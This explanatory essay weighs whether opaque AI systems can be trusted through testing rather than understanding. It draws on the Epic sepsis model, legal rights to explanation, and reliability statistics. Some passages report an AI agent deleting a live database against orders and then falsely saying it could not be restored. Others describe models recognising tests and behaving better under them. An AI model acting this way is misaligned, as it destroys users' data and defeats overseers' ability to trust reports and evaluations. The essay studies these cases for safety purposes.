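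Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. Engineers would divide a task into steps that resemble human reasoning, write as much as possible in ordinary code and limit what each neural component could do. They wouldn't build a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict. Conjecture's *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* describes the aim as running instructions like those someone might write for an intern. The roadmap calls neural networks and language models the best-known tools for such tasks so far, so this programme too would mostly restrict networks rather than replace them.

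A much smaller project, which recruited through the volunteer programme AI Safety Camp, does want a replacement. Its leader hopes to design the algorithms of intelligence directly and keep them fixed while the system's model of the world grows. The first problem is how such a system could discover useful concepts such as "tree" or "grab an object". Steven Byrnes objected that success could be dangerous, because a better algorithm would probably need far less computing, so many more people could run very capable AI and governments would find it harder to control. This danger gives some people who think a replacement is possible a reason not to build one. The leader agreed with Byrnes about the risk and said that anyone who got such a system working should keep the code secret.

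### Telling results from dogma

The history offers a good deal of support for the view that researchers followed results. Neural networks became dominant despite long periods out of fashion. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whom Klinger and colleagues quote, takes hope from this. He says backpropagation was "cool math" that accomplished little for decades, and he thinks his own work might need another couple of decades too. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 appeared, fewer than 4% of papers at the leading conferences had a language-model keyword. Most of the growth in such papers came after ChatGPT showed what language models could do. Nanda's team turned away from sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than a simpler method.

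Both explanations could be partly true. Results may have brought researchers to deep learning, and the money and tools that followed may now keep them there. For example, companies kept investing in language models while OpenAI's pretraining stalled. They could have done so out of dogma, but they could equally have been responding to the gains from reinforcement learning.

An experiment on peer review could test whether reviewers are prejudiced in favour of neural networks. Researchers could write two versions of a paper with the same scores and costs, one describing a neural network and the other a program search, and send each version to 200 reviewers. If the method made no difference, the percentages of reviewers recommending acceptance would typically differ by about five points by chance. A 15-point gap in favour of the network would be strong evidence of prejudice.

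Funders could test the later links by giving teams equal computing, time and engineering help to develop different methods. If program search then improved as steeply as networks did, researchers who follow results should start moving to it within a few years, as they did with networks after 2012. If they stayed away even though it matched networks with the same resources, habit or belief would explain their choice better than results would.

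## Why people accept systems they cannot explain

A researcher who doubts deep learning can still have good career reasons to work on it. A hospital, bank, court or firm has less to gain from an unreliable system, because it has to deal with the errors. The two assumptions could lead it to adopt one anyway. Managers won't ask the seller to explain how the system works if they think opacity is natural, or compare it with alternatives if they think nothing else could do the job. Nobody is to blame, either, for a mistake that could not have been foreseen. Scholars have described each of these steps, but mostly by analysing arguments and known failures rather than observing how organisations decide what to buy.

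### Taking opacity as natural

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls it a category error to describe a computer system as a pure black box. People who deploy a system have judged it good enough for some purpose, so they must have had reasons that others can ask about. For example, it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular online advert, but advertising companies know from clicks and profits that the system is worth running.

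On this view, people can understand a system without following its calculations. They can study its design by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed applicants repay more often. The correlation may be strong, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Anyone who knows the model uses clothing has grounds to reject it.

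Kroll sees inscrutability as a choice by the people who control a system, and sometimes as the result of laziness. He argues that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but the law still holds them to a standard of care.

Kroll goes too far in claiming that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center couldn't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, even though it could see every weight. This barely weakens his main argument, because he thinks careful validation matters much more than explaining the mechanism in detail. Language models are a harder problem for him, because he assumes that someone built the system for a specific purpose, while developers train language models for almost any use. If a hospital uses one to decide which patients to see first, there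 may be no design document for that task, and the hospital has to write the requirements itself.

### Assuming that the product works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that even critics of AI tend to assume it works. They worry that a system is biased, open to misuse or unexplained, without asking whether it does its job. People who call for explanations can make the same mistake. For example, telling a rejected loan applicant how to improve their score helps only if the score measures something relevant.

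To show how often this assumption fails, Raji and colleagues selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, from a database of more than 800 compiled with the help of journalists. They sorted the failures into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could succeed, as with predicting criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features |
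| Failures after release | Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in unexpected ways |
| Communication failures | The seller exaggerates or misdescribes what the system can do |

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme even though its pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

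Because Raji and colleagues selected failures, their collection can't show what proportion of AI products fail. They also called fears of losing control over very capable AI "extremely premature", a judgment that looks less reasonable now. But a product can fail even if it uses a strong model, so each product still needs checking despite the progress since 2022. They cite research showing that many systems sold to public agencies as AI are simple rules written by hand, so buyers were accepting unreliable systems that didn't use neural networks at all.

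### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released a model that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. As in the heart survey, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

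In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published an independent test using the records of 27,697 adults who had stayed in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the US public health agency's criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. They left out scores that came after a clinician had already acted, since a warning by then is too late to help. The AUROC was only 0.63.

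| Hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics from doctors | 183 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. The last row matters most to a buyer because it compares the model with what doctors were already doing. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one with sepsis whom the doctors hadn't treated in time.

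The two results differ mainly because Epic defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

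Epic objected that the Michigan team had set the alert threshold too low, which would produce more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. The threshold doesn't affect the AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account. The fall in deaths is more relevant to whether the system helps, but care may have improved for other reasons. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

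Epic's model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that a person can read, rather than a neural network. Outsiders couldn't read it because Epic kept it secret. A doctor who saw the list of inputs might well have asked why it included antibiotics.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and lets each hospital adjust it to its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

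| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model is harder to interpret than a weighted sum, but it performed better at every site. It still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

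### Who answers for a mistake

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, argue that people shield the makers of deep learning systems from blame when they describe the systems as magical and beyond current science, yet accurate enough to reveal someone's character or future. The accuracy is a reason to use a system, and if it does harm, its makers can say they couldn't have known because no one understands how it works. Campolo and Crawford distinguish this kind of talk from hype that covers up failure, because it appears when systems succeed.

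Their main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret, and suggested a link to prenatal hormones. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans and proposed a more ordinary explanation. Gay and straight people differed on average in how often they wore glasses, make-up or beards, and in the angle at which they photographed themselves. The network could have used these differences rather than facial information that people cannot interpret.

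The evidence for enchanted determinism concerns how people talk. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes the critique as showing that people use claims of magic to avoid responsibility, but whether this strategy works is a separate question. It failed for Air Canada in 2024, after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

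An incident in July 2025 shows how the question arises with AI agents. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked.

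That answer is a post-hoc explanation, and there is no evidence that it describes what happened in the network. Such answers need checking. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. But they had traced the computation and found that Claude used parallel routes instead.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Software companies had used this precaution for years, and Replit could add it without knowing why the agent had disobeyed. This supports Kroll's view that the people in control could have prevented the harm. If Replit had treated the deletion as an unavoidable quirk of neural networks, it might have overlooked this simple fix.

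### What people do with explanations

Demanding an explanation helps only if people can use it to catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which first appeared in 2018, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing inside a model helps people do this. The version published in 2021 covers 3,800 people, 1,250 of them in the first experiment. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw a black box, and the model displayed either two or eight facts about each flat. The predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants saw.

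People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow them more closely. When the model made a large error, such as overpricing a small flat with an unusual number of bathrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting it than people with the black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overwhelmed them.

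The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so an experienced surveyor might do better. Those who saw the model's weights weren't taught how to look for errors. The study shows that making a model visible isn't enough, but not that interpretability is useless. An engineer can use a readable model to find a bad input before release, as someone could have done with the antibiotics in Epic's model.

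In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues studied whether people want interpretable AI. In seven studies with 2,475 participants, people valued interpretability in many uses of AI, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy under those same conditions, they prioritized accuracy.

That preference makes sense if the accuracy figures are right. A patient would reasonably choose an unexplained diagnosis that is right 95% of the time over an explained one that is right 80% of the time. In practice, the buyer often has only the seller's figure. A hospital that accepted Epic's secrecy because Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 could have ended up with an unexplained model with an AUROC of 0.63.

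Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. People were faster with a language model's explanations than with search results and about as accurate overall, but they trusted wrong explanations too much.

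Such explanations can improve average results while letting more of the model's errors through. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person follows the model in 70% of cases, they will be right 74% of the time and will accept a wrong answer from the model in 14% of cases. If explanations persuade them to follow it in 90% of cases, those figures rise to 78% and 18%. A manager who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the explanations helped staff supervise the model.

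### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that lenders couldn't use an algorithm if it was too complex for them to give accurate reasons for a refusal. A 2023 circular added that lenders couldn't simply tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form.

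The bureau has since withdrawn both circulars. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawals did not change. But they no longer have an official statement that the duty rules out algorithms they can't explain.

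A lender can calculate reasons for a black box's decision with Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors behind it. Suppose low income alone would lower a typical score of 70 by 10 points and missed payments alone would lower it by 20, but together they would lower it by 50. Low income accounts for 10 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, for an average of 20. Missed payments account for 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, for an average of 30. A letter giving the applicant these reasons would therefore list missed payments first.

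This calculation needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a neural network. But the result depends on whom the applicant is compared with. If the other person also has a low income, the applicant's income would explain none of the difference. A lender can therefore satisfy a demand for reasons without understanding its model, and the applicant cannot easily tell whether another method would have given a different list of reasons.

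In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision that relied on certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that high-risk systems include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy.

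It is unclear when the right took effect. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right, is in another chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, doesn't list it among the changes. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require developers to tell their customers how a system works. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that the right doesn't yet cover any system, or that the bank lacks the information it needs to answer a request.

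Europeans also have an older right to an explanation under data protection law. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't meet this requirement. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For a neural network, finding the smallest change in the data that would alter the result can be very hard, but checking one particular change only requires running the model again.

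### Ordinary reasons for accepting a system

Hospitals often choose predictive models for convenience. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their records software. These models are easy to switch on, while a model from another company needs a new contract and a connection to the patient records. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients. Testing costs money, and a small hospital may have no one who can do it.

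Secrecy also prevents buyers from asking useful questions, as it did with Epic's first model and with COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. Competition could also discourage careful examination. A bank that spends a year examining a system may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful.

Accepting a system with many errors can also be reasonable. At Emory Healthcare, about a quarter of the patients flagged by Epic's second model had sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one case takes about 20 minutes. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile, even if nobody could explain the alerts.

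Given these causes, the two assumptions explain less than critics of deep learning suggest. Epic's first model and COMPAS were not neural networks, so people can't have adopted them because they believed nobody can understand neural networks. A vaguer belief that computers are beyond questioning might have contributed. More than 100 organisations kept Epic's first model when the same company offered a better one, so a belief that no alternative exists can't explain their choice either.

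The assumptions could matter more when the product is a neural network. A buyer who thinks all neural networks are unavoidably opaque may not ask what the developer knows about the product's failures. A buyer who thinks nothing else can match a network at predicting from tables of data may overlook a readable model that does equally well. No study described here measured how often buyers reason this way. No readable system has the same abilities as a neural network on open-ended language tasks, but buyers could still compare the network with people's work. For example, a hospital choosing a language model to summarise patients' notes could compare its summaries with the ones its doctors already write.

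## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

A hospital can test a language model by comparing its summaries with doctors' summaries, without understanding how the model works. Whether testing is enough depends on how rare and how serious the failures are. A test that easily shows a model is right nine times in ten may be useless for showing that it almost never does something disastrous.

### Aspirin, lithium and asthma

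Medicine has long relied on this kind of evidence. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that many good treatments were in use before anyone could explain why they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by relying on a wrong explanation. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as they could because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

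London adds that a doctor's judgement depends on associations in the brain that nobody can inspect, and that a computer model is at least easier to test. He would allow an unexplained system only for the specific tasks on which it had been validated, after a trial against ordinary care, and would keep checking it afterwards. He argues that patients would be harmed if a hospital chose a simpler model that missed more cases.

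He says that the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk was right about who would die under normal care, because those patients normally received intensive care. He recommends being clear about which question the data can answer. This is good advice, but the model would have passed accuracy tests on the same hospitals' records, because the patients with asthma in those records had received the same treatment. Researchers noticed the problem because a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers risk.

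The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm was more specific about when an unexplained answer is good enough. In "In defense of the black box", also from 2019, she accepts one when a mistake does little harm compared with the benefit of a success. If an unwanted advert costs a cent and a successful one earns a dollar, the adverts pay for themselves once about one in a hundred succeeds, even if nobody knows why. She also accepts a black box that gives the best results available, even if its mistakes do serious harm, as when AI helps radiologists detect cancers. Finally, she values black boxes for the research questions they raise. A network trained on photographs of the retina could tell men's eyes from women's, a difference nobody had noticed, and researchers then set out to find what it was.

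Holm warns that a brittle model can have blind spots its users haven't measured. It also matters whether a person checks the model's answer before acting on it, as a doctor does with what an AI finds in a scan. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against medical black boxes that act on their own, but not against every unexplained system. The blogger mathbabe, in *black box auditing is fine* (2024), goes further than London or Holm, calling explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense and urging auditors to test for harm instead.

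### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester tries *n* inputs chosen at random from the ones it will meet in use. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out values of *p* that would have made a clean run unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest value left is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

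*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about one in 63,000. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. The last column shows what this takes if an expert needs ten minutes for each answer.

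| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 working years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 2,500 working years |

Drug trials have the same limit. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain side effect, the trial shows only that fewer than about one patient in 500 will have it. For many uses of AI, knowing that failures are that rare is good enough. But if people asked a chatbot a billion questions a day, even one failure in 100,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day.

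### Testing software for aircraft

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. The requirement left out software faults, and they argued that exempting software was unreasonable.

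The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

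Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. From this trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the last of those bugs alone would take 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

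Littlewood and Strigini describe the problem with a simple formula. If a program has run for *T* hours without failing, and nobody has any other reason to trust it, then

chance of lasting another *t* hours = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs strong grounds for it before testing begins, such as a simple design or long experience with very similar products.

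Both papers are about hand-written programs that people could read, so the limits apply to any complex software that people judge only by its behaviour, including neural networks. The limits also aren't fixed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the automatic marking of answers could be trusted. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, but considers this unlikely to be practical in every case. According to Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, expensive analyses that claim accidents are improbable enough to permit operation are often wrong.

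Few uses of AI need the reliability of an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately reliable robot could make surgery safer, because human surgeons fail quite often. This supports London's view that AI should be compared with whatever people would do without it.

### New inputs, shared faults and updates

The rule of three assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the real ones. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of typed letters and 5% of handwritten ones. If one letter in a thousand is handwritten, the model fails on about 0.015% of letters overall. In an office where one letter in ten is handwritten, the same model fails on about 0.5%, more than 30 times the rate. Epic's first sepsis model likewise ranked patients much better in some health systems than in others. Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem, because an attacker who finds one failing input can use it repeatedly.

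Every copy of a model has the same weights, so copies also share their faults, whereas two doctors have different blind spots. Suppose a hospital uses a second system to check the first, and each is wrong 1% of the time. Both would be wrong in one case in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but in one case in 100 if their errors were identical.

Developing the second system separately helps less than one might hope, because the two systems can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. Language models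 also share errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues reported that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Finally, developers replace their models every few months. At 1,000 checked answers a day, a tester would need 300 days to complete 300,000 trials, and by then the developer would probably have released a new version. Results for the old version are still some evidence about the new one if the two are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so a short list of changes can't show that two versions are similar either.

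### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The best models of 2026 still fail often enough for fairly small tests to reveal it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to answer consistently, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

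Chance alone would produce much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Errors accumulate the same way over a long job, as they can in Cyc's long arguments, unless something catches them.

These figures show that testing can expose a weakness, and roughly where it lies, without anyone having to explain the networks. They don't measure the failure rate for ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

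### Tests that a model can recognise

A medicine has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but a language model can behave differently when tested, because its input may reveal that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations of some kind, but never in one it has identified as a test. If it recognised every test, 300,000 trials without misbehaviour would provide no evidence about that 1%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Researchers can look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that such reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

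Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the company's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

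The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

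### Boiten's objection

In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues that the tools of software engineering don't work on large neural networks and that professionals shouldn't use these networks for anything serious. He considers the problem fundamental, so he doesn't expect better technology to remove it.

Engineers manage a large program by dividing it into parts, each with a stated job. They can test a payment module by itself, reuse it in another product and repair it without touching the rest. Boiten argues that a neural network has no internal structure that corresponds to its functions. People can therefore test only the whole system, on a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and the same input may produce different outputs. When they find a fault, they have to retrain the network, which may break something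 that used to work.

One reply is that engineers can divide the system around the network into separate parts. A proof checker can reject a model's bad proofs, and a separate test database can limit the damage an agent does, however the network works. Another is that Boiten's rule would forbid a network that had outperformed doctors in a well-run trial, and London would call that a harmful preference. Ordinary engineering also doesn't deliver everything Boiten's comparison suggests. Conventional programmers wrote the programs in the 1993 papers, and nobody could show that those programs were extremely reliable.

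The 2026 neuron studies weaken Boiten's claim about internal structure, since most of the neurons they examined had one main role. But even a neuron whose role has been identified is not a module that an engineer can test alone and then rely on elsewhere, because nobody specified what it has to do and its effect depends on many other neurons. Boiten's point about repairs is also hard to answer, because although developers can rerun their old tests after retraining, those tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check.

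### What a look inside can add

Even a partial understanding of a model can help testers decide what to test. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose only when a prescription mixes two units of weight, which happens once in 100,000 prescriptions. A tester who draws prescriptions at random needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A tester who has traced how the network handles units and seen that it ignores the second one can find the fault by writing ten such prescriptions. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they read a circuit in their sparse model, predicted that long nested lists would confuse it, and then tested some such lists.

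Looking inside a model can also show that a good test result is misleading. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model did well in tests for harmful behaviour, but it sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Some of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the tests, and running the same tests again would not have revealed this. The size of the effect is uncertain, because suppressing a feature can disturb other parts of the computation.

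Understanding a network could also supply the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini found testing can't provide. Both toy networks that compute "exactly one" pass all four possible tests, and only their weights show how they will handle an input of one half. Current methods provide much less understanding of large models, though, since attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts.

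Internal checks also need testing. If a probe for deception catches all 300 known examples, its miss rate could still be as high as one in 100 by the rule of three, and deception by a more capable model may not resemble those examples.

A reliable probe could still replace much testing. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on a model's failure rate. A probe that caught 80% of the remaining failures would lower the limit for undetected failures to one in 5,000, which would otherwise take 15,000 such trials. The 80% figure is hard to establish because it has to hold for failures that the tests never produced.
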